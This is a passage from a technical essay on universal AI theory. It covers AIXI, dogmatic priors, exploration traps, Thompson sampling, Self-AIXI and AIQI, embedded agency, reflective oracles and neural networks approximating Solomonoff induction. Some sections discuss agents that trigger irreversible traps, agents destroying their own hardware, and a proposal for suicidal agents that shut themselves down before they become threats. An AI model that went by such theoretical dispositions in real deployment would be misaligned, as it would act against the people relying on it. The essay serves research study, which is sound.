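Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to a world in which pulling the right lever once makes the reward 0 for ever, whatever the agent does afterwards. It assigns the other 0.05 to a world in which the right lever always gives a reward of 1. Its expected reward per step is 0.05 from the right lever and 0.5 from the left, so it pulls left. The left lever gives 0.5 in both worlds, so the result doesn't change the agent's beliefs, and it pulls left again. If the right lever really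 gives 1, the agent will miss half the available reward for ever, even though it always correctly predicts the rewards it receives.

Planning further ahead doesn't make the agent explore here. In the earlier lever example, a wrong try lost only 0.5, so the agent would explore if enough pulls remained. Here a wrong try loses all later reward, and the comparison is between 0.05 and 0.5 per step whether ten pulls remain or ten billion.

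A predictor with the same beliefs would recover as soon as it watched somebody else pull the right lever and collect a reward of 1. It would lose about 4.3 bits (minus the base-2 logarithm of 0.05) on that observation, and from then on it would know which world it was in.

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a universal prior can tie AIXI to almost any behaviour in this way. They call such a prior *dogmatic*. Their construction starts with any computable policy and a small number ε. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure from it. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. (Only the ratio matters, so the weights needn't add up to one.)

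While the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights never changes. With ε = 0.1, the threatening environment keeps about 91 per cent of the weight. On a scale where the best possible reward is 1, departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore sticks to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward under the ordinary mixture is more than ε.

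Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, contains a similar proof. It gives each environment a twin that differs only in punishing disobedience, and shifts most of the weight to the twins.

The new prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it hardly affects prediction. By dominance, a predictor using it would lose at most 4.3 bits more than one using the ordinary mixture, again with ε = 0.1. The invariance theorem protects predictors in this way against a bad choice of reference machine. But a change of machine that adds about four bits to a predictor's loss can determine everything an agent ever does, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no equivalent protection.

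Even in a prediction task where AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right. Tossing a coin would get half of them right. An agent that cares only about its next reward is an exception, because a threat about the distant future can't deter it.

The theorem also undermines the Legg–Hutter score. Whichever machine is used for scoring, AIXI can be defined with another machine that makes its score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. And for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a scoring machine that rates it almost as high as AIXI.

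Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the machines that produce it unnatural. Requiring a short translation program to and from some standard machine might exclude these machines, but it brings back the problem of choosing a natural one. The theorem shows that AIXI's universality does not prevent it from behaving absurdly, but not that it would do so on an ordinary machine.

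### Giving up too soon

AIXI can also stop exploring without any threat of permanent punishment. In 2010, Laurent Orseau refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is asymptotically optimal. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea of his proof is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a much smaller set of hypotheses, which can be described using two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives nothing until it unlocks at some unknown time, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the right lever never unlocking, 1/4 to it being unlocked from the start, and the remaining 1/4 to later unlocking times. Each reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before.

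At the start, trying the right lever once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always pulling left, so it is worth trying. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the lever will never unlock is 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore pulls left from then on, even if the right lever unlocks at step 200 and would have given twice the reward forever after.

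Given its beliefs and its impatience, the agent correctly judges that exploring is too unlikely to succeed to justify the lost reward. An agent can therefore make the best decision under its own prior at every step and still never discover the best thing to do.

### Exploring by sampling a world

One remedy is *Thompson sampling*, a method dating from 1933. The agent draws one possible world at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that world were real, instead of averaging over all the worlds it considers possible. After a while it draws again. In the first example, each draw has a 5 per cent chance of selecting the world where the right lever pays, so the agent takes an average of 20 draws to try that lever. If the lever does pay, the agent corrects its false belief.

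Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that Thompson sampling works in any countable class of environments that contains the true one, such as the class of all computable environments. The agent's expected shortfall, compared with the best it could do from its current position, shrinks to zero. The true world never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it, while worlds that wrongly predict a better outcome lose their weight once the agent acts on them and sees the results. The theorem gives no rate, so nobody can say in advance how long the agent will take.

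A stronger result compares the learning agent with one that knew its environment from the start. The learning agent's average reward per step catches up with the informed agent's, but only if mistakes are recoverable and the rate of discounting meets certain conditions. In a recoverable environment, an agent could follow the worst possible policy for a long time, switch to the best one, and still get nearly all the value that remained. A world where touching a lever once brings zero reward forever is not recoverable.

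Thompson sampling can also waste a lot of effort. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a safe lever pays slightly less than 1 and there are many other levers. One of the others pays exactly 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. Suppose the safe lever pays 0.99 and there are 1,000 others. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of them on average before it finds the best one. Even if it pulled each only once, it would need about 50,000 further pulls to make up the lost reward. An agent that maximises expected reward and discounts the future heavily enough would keep pulling the safe lever.

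Simpler kinds of exploration don't give the same guarantee. For instance, an agent that acts at random less and less often may miss an opportunity that appears only at ever longer intervals. More sophisticated methods have a limit too. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment.

### The price of trying everything

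If the trap in the lever example is real, Thompson sampling will eventually trigger it. The agent then gets zero reward forever but still counts as asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, "because they might contain ...".

Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this warning. Their theorem covers any agent whose shortfall tends to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided that no course of action in the real environment brings almost the maximum reward forever. For such an agent, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or eventually become impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that cannot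 cause its own destruction has lost much of its ability to act.

The proof starts by supposing that the agent tries some sequence of actions only a finite number of times, say 50. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st try. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to try again. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries, so the agent must keep trying every sequence of actions. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about one in 23,000.

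One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out forever. A learner that can't rule out any computable world has the same doubt about every dangerous action, no matter how often that action has hurt it.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't apply to an agent that knows enough to exclude some environments from the start. It is most troubling for AIXI, which is meant to begin with no knowledge of the world. Cohen and colleagues think the theorem makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look reasonable. An agent that stops may miss large rewards, but it avoids finding every trap within its reach, as it would if it explored forever.

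Their own proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee normally takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes lets the mentor act instead, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. This guarantee is much more modest than optimality in every environment, and it assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the mentor's true policy. In a simple test with a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents. But it relies on the mentor to know which experiments to avoid, so it is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

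### Turning planning into prediction

If prediction has the best guarantees in the theory, how much of an agent could consist of prediction? *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defined Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour instead of searching through future actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get if it took that action and then behaved as it currently expects to. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

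Each action Self-AIXI chooses becomes part of the data from which it predicts its own behaviour. If it finds a slightly better action, it will predict that it will act better in future, and its estimates will take this into account. Similarly, a person who has learned to drive can decide whether to overtake without planning each turn of the wheel, because they can count on steering competently.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward, calculated under its own mixture of environments, converges to AIXI's. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that trying an unusual action doesn't, on average, lead to situations where its policy is much further from optimal. They conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases. In small experiments, a practical version of Self-AIXI beat a practical version of AIXI in three environments and matched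 it in two.

An agent that converges to AIXI's behavior also has its faults. If a dogmatic prior would keep AIXI at the left lever, the agent will stay there too. Catt and colleagues deliberately avoided the stronger standard of asymptotic optimality, partly because agents that meet it "also die with certainty".

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts only the total reward that will follow each action. The total over the next 20 steps, for example, isn't known until those steps are over. AIQI therefore keeps several interleaved records, each with totals at widely spaced steps, so that every total it needs is already complete when it makes a prediction.

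Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI will eventually act within any chosen margin of optimal. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, their theorem requires at least 2,000 reward levels and at most one random action in 2,000. They also repair the argument for Self-AIXI by replacing the unproven assumption with a small amount of random exploration.

Both proofs require a "grain of truth". For AIQI, this means that its hypotheses must include the correct distribution of its own future rewards. This condition is demanding because those rewards depend on how AIQI will behave, so its hypotheses must also account for its own behavior.

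With either design, the agent risks missing opportunities if it doesn't explore and falling into traps if it does. If AIQI has two levers and takes one action in 2,000 at random, it will pull the right lever about once in every 4,000 pulls, even if it never chooses to. An agent can use prediction instead of planning, but it still needs data about the actions it would otherwise avoid.

AIQI also depends on having generated its own data. Kim and Lee prove that if another policy produced the history, AIQI may fail to learn to act well, even in cases where AIXI would succeed. This is because AIQI learns how much reward followed each action when the other policy chose the actions. If the data came from a driver who always brakes too late on motorways, AIQI would learn that joining a motorway ends badly, even though a driver who braked in time would be fine.

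### Other people's actions and one's own

People learn most of what they know about danger from others, and studying recordings of others is far safer than experimenting, but the recordings are easy to misread. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, explains that another person's action is evidence because it reflects what that person knew and wanted. A learner gets no new information about the world from choosing its own action.

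Suppose one of two levers pays out, with equal probability, and a learner watches recordings of a demonstrator who knows which one it is and pulls it 90 per cent of the time. When the demonstrator pulls left, the learner should be 90 per cent confident that the left lever pays out. The learner then enters a new room with two such levers and no demonstrator, and pulls left at random. The probability that left pays out is still 50 per cent, but a naive imitator that treats its own pull like the pulls it has watched will be 90 per cent confident that it does.

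AIXI doesn't make this mistake, because its hypotheses take actions as inputs and don't predict them. A system that learns to continue whole transcripts, including what the people in them did, can make it. Ortega and Daniel Braun give a correction in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008). Under their rule, the agent uses the world's responses to its actions to update its beliefs, but doesn't treat the actions themselves as evidence.

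Ortega uses this rule to build a universal agent without rewards. Each hypothesis is a program that generates an entire interaction of actions and observations, and shorter programs can have more weight. On its turn, the agent samples an action from its prediction of what would come next. Its target is what the world would have produced at that point if the world had continued instead. For example, the world might present a series of questions with answers, then leave one answer blank for the agent to fill in.

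Ortega links watching with acting by assuming that something like a coin toss determines who fills each gap. The agent must not be able to tell beforehand whether it will see the answer or have to supply it, and the toss must not depend on what the answer is. The answers the agent sees are then a fair sample of those it has to give, so the bound on a predictor's total error carries over to the agent's actions.

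If the coin is fair, each correct answer is fixed, and the program behind the world has a weight of 2^(−1000), the agent will make at most about 693 mistakes on average, however long the interaction lasts. If it has to fill nine gaps out of ten, the bound rises to about 6,200, because it sees fewer answers for each one it must give.

This is the closest anyone in this literature comes to showing that watching is enough, but the result depends heavily on the coin toss. Real teachers choose what to demonstrate. If a surgeon let a trainee take over only when the next step was unusual, the steps the trainee had watched would be a poor guide to the ones they had to perform. Ortega says explicitly that the theorem guarantees neither high reward nor safety. An agent that learned from reckless demonstrators would become reckless. Ortega also notes that when several hypotheses fit everything seen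 so far, the agent can separate them only by taking actions for which they predict different results.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, known for the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want AI to rely much more on such experiments. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities "by learning predominantly from experience". They say that training on human data has produced extremely general systems, but according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they argue that progress from human data alone is slowing. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post sympathetic to their view, describes their central claim as the idea that a machine that learns only to imitate what people already know has no dependable way of finding out anything new.

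Ortega starts from nearly the opposite observation, that people acquire much of their intelligence second-hand. The two positions are more compatible than they look. Ortega's bound measures the agent against whoever or whatever fills the gaps, so it gives no reason to expect the agent to do better than that source, whereas Silver and Sutton are interested in agents that do.

How much new experience a system needs to go beyond its training text depends on the subject. A proof needs no new observations of the physical world, so a system could in principle do this in mathematics by reasoning and checking its own work. Reasoning alone can't establish whether an untested drug is safe, so somebody has to run an experiment if no recorded data settles the question.

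Silver's new London laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing an extreme version of the project. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills upwards, with no pre-training. Such a system would test learning from raw data much more directly than any language model does, but so far it is only an aim.

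The theorem about traps suggests that this approach will be easiest where a learner can recover from its mistakes. A program can lose a million games of Go and start again each time, so it can try almost anything, but a robot learning to handle chemicals can't safely do that. Developers can let the robot practise in a simulator first, as they do with self-driving cars, but somebody has to build the simulator, and the robot can learn there only what the builders already knew about acids and flames.

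## Whether the theory covers a learner that is part of its world

AIXI's definition treats the agent and the world as separate, connected only by the agent's actions and by the observations and rewards that come back. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. A real learner is an *embedded agent*, which runs on hardware inside the world it is learning about. AIXI's definition has no obvious place for events that destroy this hardware, such as a robot spilling acid on the circuits it needs to learn from the accident.

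### Missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can run AIXI, so none of them describes a world with AIXI in it. This is not a problem if AIXI is outside the world, because a hypothesis can then take AIXI's actions as given and predict only what follows from them.

The theory runs into trouble when the world contains AIXI's own reasoning or something equally hard to compute. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI also cannot consider other AIXI agents. When two AIXI agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment, and nothing guarantees that either agent's mixture gives any weight to its true environment. The bound on total prediction error depends on that weight, so it no longer applies.

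Computable learners have a finite version of this problem. If a learner tests a thousand models of the world and runs each for one second, it takes a thousand seconds, so no model can simulate the whole learner step by step in its one second.

### The anvil

In the standard example, a robot controlled by AIXI holds an anvil over the cabinet that contains its processor. It has seen anvils crush boxes, so it can predict what its camera will show as the anvil falls. What it expects after that is less clear, because many of its hypotheses return an observation and a reward after every action, forever. Under some of them, the camera image goes black but the rewards continue and may be good. The robot has never seen its own processor crushed, so no observation has ruled these hypotheses out.

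AIXI could learn from smaller accidents. If a knock on the cabinet makes the picture flicker and a harder knock blanks it for a second, a short program that extends the pattern will predict that crushing the cabinet leaves no picture. But a knock might also damage the memory and change what the robot does next. AIXI cannot represent that change in its behavior, because its planning assumes it will keep choosing actions by the same rule whatever happens to the cabinet.

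This matters for learning from raw data because every physical learner is made of the same matter as the things it observes. LessWrong's *Embedded Agency* page points out that agents are made of parts that are not agents, such as bits and atoms. A computer that learns from a webcam and microphone warms the room, and the microphone picks up its fan. If it publishes forecasts of share prices, they may move the prices. Its data therefore depend partly on its own calculations, which are too hard for any of its hypotheses to predict.

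### Lost probability as death or as ignorance

AIXI's mixture contains something that resembles death. Some of its programs stop producing output, so the probabilities it assigns to the next observation can sum to less than one. An agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions, so Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

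Death counts as zero reward, so it is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But the agent still has to learn which actions lead to death, and it learns nothing about the effects of an action it never tries, such as jumping off a cliff.

Surviving also makes the agent more confident that it is safe. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two worlds, identical except that one has a 1 per cent chance of death at each step. Only about one agent in 150 would survive 500 steps in the risky world, so an agent that does survive them will favour the safe world by about 150 to 1, even if it is in the risky one. Survival is evidence of safety, but the agent can never receive the opposite evidence, because it would have to die to get it. Martin and colleagues prove that, under the Solomonoff prior, the agent's estimate of its risk of death on the path it actually follows shrinks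 to zero, whatever the true risk.

They also suggest that the suicidal behaviour all-negative rewards produce could be useful, because such an agent might destroy itself once it was able to, before it became a threat. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program can stop producing output because it is stuck in a loop, which is unrelated to whether the agent dies. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The agent then considers every way of dividing it among possible futures and judges each policy by the division that is worst for that policy.

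Reading the missing probability as death or as ignorance can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the calculation assumes the worst that could follow, which is a reward of 1 per step because the world has no smaller reward, and always taking the risk is worth 4/3.

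When the lowest possible reward is zero, the two readings agree. The ignorance reading makes some values easier to approximate, but Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. This reading also removes AIXI's built-in representation of death, so the agent would have to learn about anvils the way it learns about everything else.

### What has a proof behind it

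Writers on AI safety had long assumed that AIXI could not work as an embedded agent. In a post introducing the paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth (2025) reports searching for a solid formal proof of this without finding one. The paper tests the most direct fix, which is to have the hypotheses predict the agent's actions too. The resulting agent, *Joint AIXI*, applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, including actions, and plans using its predictions.

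Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even in a world that only returns the agent's last action. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses include a short program for this rule, so its total log loss stays below a fixed limit. But on some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's loss from predicting the world's replies grows without limit.

The reason is that dominance limits the loss on the whole history, not on the replies alone. Over 1,000 cycles, a program that picks each action by coin toss and then copies it as the reply loses 1,000 bits, all on the actions. Solomonoff's predictor can't lose much more than that overall. But if it predicts the actions fairly well and loses only 800 bits on them, the limit still allows it to lose 200 bits on the replies.

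In the proof, an adversary uses the predictor's own probabilities to choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because they have no useful guarantee about the actions of an agent that lies outside its own hypothesis class. They leave open whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. They show that rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, as Solomonoff did, removes the failure in every deterministic world that keeps responding. Whether it does so in worlds that involve chance is an open question. The theorem therefore shows a gap in the guarantee, but it doesn't show that an embedded AIXI would behave badly, and it has no bearing on whether the original AIXI would drop the anvil.

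### Reflective oracles

A more thorough repair includes the agent in its own hypotheses about the world. The obstacle is easiest to see in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player has unlimited computing power and a copy of the other's program. If each runs the other's program to predict its move, neither ever finishes.

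In computer science, an *oracle* is a hypothetical device that gives programs answers no program could compute. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one that can tell a program whether another program prints 1 with a probability greater than, say, 50 per cent, even if that other program consults the same oracle. An oracle for the halting problem doesn't help here, because it covers only ordinary programs, not those that consult it.

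A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to print 1, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. Either fixed answer would then be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this paradox by answering with a fair coin toss, so the program prints 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is false. The oracle may answer at random only when the true probability equals the threshold in the question, which here is one half. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists.

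Agents that use it can treat other agents like any other part of the environment. When they play each other, they reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent could gain by changing only its own. In matching pennies, each agent shows heads half the time.

The oracle also repairs Solomonoff's predictor. The hypotheses become all programs that can consult the oracle, which assigns any probability a program leaves unassigned. One of these programs is a predictor that dominates all of them. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that this predictor learns the copying rule, no matter who chooses the bits to be copied. Since hypotheses can now consult the predictor, one of them follows the copying rule where it applies and uses the predictor's own probabilities everywhere else. This hypothesis and the predictor differ only on the copied bits, so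 dominance limits the predictor's loss on those bits. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, that loss is at most 100 bits plus a constant.

Kusum's result covers any computable rule that predicts only part of the data, including probabilistic rules. For example, a learner could come to predict the label on each photograph without any model of which photograph comes next. This is a better guarantee for messy data than Solomonoff's original theorem, which requires a computable source for the whole stream.

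Fallenstein and colleagues make a strong assumption about the world, which is that a program with access to the agent's own oracle could compute the laws of physics. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency* that reflective oracles let us reason about agents in the same way as the rest of the environment, but that the resulting models "still have several major limitations". Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective version of AIXI excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Their main reservation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

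### Agents that learn to predict each other

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives some weight to what the others actually do. This condition is hard to meet because the best reply to a set of strategies often lies outside the set, just as Putnam's recipe produces a sequence that the predictor can't learn. A player who replies optimally may therefore do something the others had ruled out.

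*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to build a large set of strategies that avoids this problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) finds that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies one. Its set contains every computable strategy and the best replies of players who hold suitable beliefs over the set.

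Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. One concerns matching pennies with a tiny random amount added to each reward. A rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails are exactly equally good, and the added amounts almost always break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set contains only countably many games, so arbitrary amounts can't occur. The oracle also has enough control over the missing probability to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

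Players who know the rules of a repeated game end up playing almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. So do players who explore by Thompson sampling, even if they don't know the rules or that other players exist. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, and with it these players' strategies are too. But Thompson sampling doesn't protect against traps, and a robot could still meet its guarantee after dropping the anvil.

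All the players must also share one oracle, and different oracles can give different answers. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for each equilibrium of such a game, some oracle produces it, so drivers who consult different oracles may crash. Wyeth and colleagues admit that the critical assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that uses the same oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

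### An agent that predicts its own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, combines these ideas. Its agent considers whole *universes*, each a single program that produces both the agent's actions and everything else. Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but its beliefs about itself and about its environment are independent. The new framework links these beliefs, so the agent's own actions can be evidence about the world.

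This changes how the embedded agent treats agents like itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The embedded agent instead treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's. Facing an exact copy of itself, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, it would also cooperate with any player it thought more than about 71 per cent likely to make the same choice.

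The Solomonoff prior favours universes whose inhabitants resemble each other, because they have shorter descriptions, so the agent doesn't need to be told that others may be similar to it. Two unrelated agents of a million bits each take about two million bits to describe, but a universe that runs one agent twice takes little more than a million.

Decision theorists have long disputed whether an action should count as evidence in this way. The naive imitator in Ortega's lever example went wrong by treating its own random pull as a sign of which lever paid. Meulemans and colleagues answer that an agent will come to predict correctly if its hypotheses include the true universe, and they use reflective oracles to ensure that its hypotheses do. But they prove that each agent's behaviour becomes almost optimal only *by its own beliefs*, and those can stay wrong about actions it never takes.

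Genewein and colleagues say this framework addresses AIXI's failure to include itself or other universal agents in its hypotheses. That is fair as a claim about the hypotheses, since a universe program can describe an anvil that changes what the agent does next, and ordinary AIXI's hypotheses cannot. But the framework still assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and interacts with the world through an orderly sequence of actions and observations.

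Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012 with a model in which the agent is just a group of bits on the tape of the computer that runs the world, so anything in that world can overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

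## Whether trained neural networks approximate universal induction

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, but a neural network might learn to imitate it. A network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them step by step to lower the log loss of the network's predictions. With suitable training data, the predictions with the lowest log loss are the ones Solomonoff's predictor would make, even though training does not search through programs or measure their length.

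### How training can stand in for Bayes' rule

Suppose a network trains on a million sequences of coin tosses, half from a fair coin and half from a two-headed one, with no labels showing which coin produced each sequence. All 500,000 sequences from the two-headed coin begin with three heads, as do about an eighth of the others, for a total of about 562,500. The fourth toss is also heads in about 531,250 of these, or 17 out of 18. Forecasting the true frequency gives the lowest average log loss, so training pushes the network towards a forecast of 17/18 after three heads. Bayes' rule gives the same forecast, since after three heads the two-headed coin has a probability of 8/9 and the fair coin 1/9.

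For any collection of sources, a predictor's average log loss equals the loss of the Bayesian mixture of those sources plus a penalty that is zero only if the predictor agrees with the mixture. Each source's share of the training sequences acts as its prior weight.

This is *amortised inference*. The network does the heavy computation once, during training, and afterwards a single pass through it gives roughly the prediction that Bayesian updating would give. Its weights no longer change, but it still adapts to a new coin because its input includes the tosses so far. This is called in-context learning.

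If the sources are all the programs for the reference machine, with each bit of a program chosen by a coin toss, then the mixture is Solomonoff's M and the ideal network is Solomonoff's predictor. No program can calculate M, but a network can still be trained on samples from it, because drawing samples is much easier than calculating probabilities. To draw a sample, you feed random bits to the machine and record what it prints.

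The conclusion holds only if the network can represent the mixture, training finds the right weights, and there is enough data. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a 2026 review by Hutter and four colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes tests where the exact Bayesian answer is known. In 2020 Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on tosses of coins with various biases. The networks' forecasts matched the exact Bayesian ones, and their internal states corresponded to running counts of heads and tails.

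*Memory-based Meta-learning on Non-stationary Distributions* (2023), by Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, tested networks on coins whose bias changed at unknown times. Over 256 tosses, the networks' total log loss differed from that of the exact method by only about 0.01 bits. A network trained with one rule for when the changes happen did worse on data that followed another rule, and so did the exact method for the first rule. The network had therefore learned the prior in its training data, including that prior's weaknesses.

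### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks on the output of a universal machine. Their machine runs a language with seven instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, repeat a loop, or print. Each random program had 200 cells, ran for 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols. These limits avoid the halting problem but exclude anything a program would print after its thousandth step. As the limits rise, the distribution of outputs approaches M.

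The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. One was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which can look back at every earlier symbol in its input. Another was the LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory.

Larger networks predicted the programs' output better. All of them beat a benchmark calculated from the programs, which the networks never saw. But Grau-Moya and colleagues call the benchmark loose. It uses the probability of a single program for each sequence, whereas M adds up the probabilities of every program that prints the sequence, so the ideal loss could be much lower. Because M can't be calculated, nobody knows how far the networks were from it.

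Context trees, the hypotheses that the Pac-Man agent used, have an exact Bayesian predictor to compare networks against. After training on data from random trees, the largest Transformer and LSTM matched that predictor.

The networks trained on random programs were also tested on tasks outside their training, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. If they had learned something close to universal induction, they should have learned these tasks from the examples they were given. The paper's introduction reports successful transfer, but the caption for the detailed results describes only "a small increase in accuracy" for the Transformers.

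When the test sequences were four times as long as those in training, the Transformers failed, while the LSTMs got worse more gradually. The exact method for context trees handles any length. Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error over an endless sequence, so it gives no guarantee for a predictor that matches the ideal for 256 symbols and then fails. The Transformers probably failed because of the way they number the positions in a sequence, which may be fixable, but the failure shows that the theory is little guide to how a network behaves outside its training conditions.

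A network also does a fixed amount of computation per symbol, while a program may take hundreds of steps before it outputs the next one. To imitate the program directly, the network would need about as many layers as the program takes steps. Some kinds of computation have shortcuts. For a simple machine with a few internal states, the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so 1,000 steps might take a small multiple of ten layers. A model can also do more computation by writing out intermediate steps.

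Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated 137 times as many interesting programs by choosing each instruction based on the ones before it. They prove that this method still yields a Solomonoff prior, though for a different universal machine, so in effect they made the training data more useful by choosing a better reference machine.

The review goes further, suggesting that instead of designing a machine, developers can collect huge amounts of varied code, mathematics and literature, and that training on this collection amounts to using a heavily biased but approximately universal prior. The theorem does not support this, because it requires every possible program to have some chance of selection, and the review itself acknowledges that human writing does not cover the output of every program. A network trained on human text may still predict very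 well, but this will be because its training data matches its tasks.

### What a small error can cost

Networks trained in practice fall short of the ideal mixture, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, by Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng, proves bounds on the resulting error. If a network's average log loss is 0.01 bits above the mixture's, its extra squared error, averaged over all sources, is less than 0.007.

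For a single source of complexity K, the excess can be of the order of η × 2^K. Up to constant factors, this is about 10 when K is 10 and about 10 million when K is 30, while the exact mixture's own error is only of the order of 10 and 30 respectively.

Both results can hold because complex sources have little weight in the average. A source with K = 30 has a prior weight of about one in a billion, so an error of 10 million on that source adds about 0.01 to the average. Training minimizes the average loss, and correcting this error would barely change that average.

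An η of 0.01 is realistic for small problems, since the networks in the changing-coin experiment came about that close. But they predicted only 256 tosses at a time, and the total squared error over 256 tosses can't exceed 512, so the enormous errors can occur only on long sequences.

Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but can still do badly on rare tasks. They propose giving rare but important tasks a larger share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a millionth of the data, the excess error within that family can be of the order of 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. If developers raise its share to 1 per cent, the figure falls below 10. This requires someone to know in advance which tasks are important, and that person's judgement becomes part of the prior.

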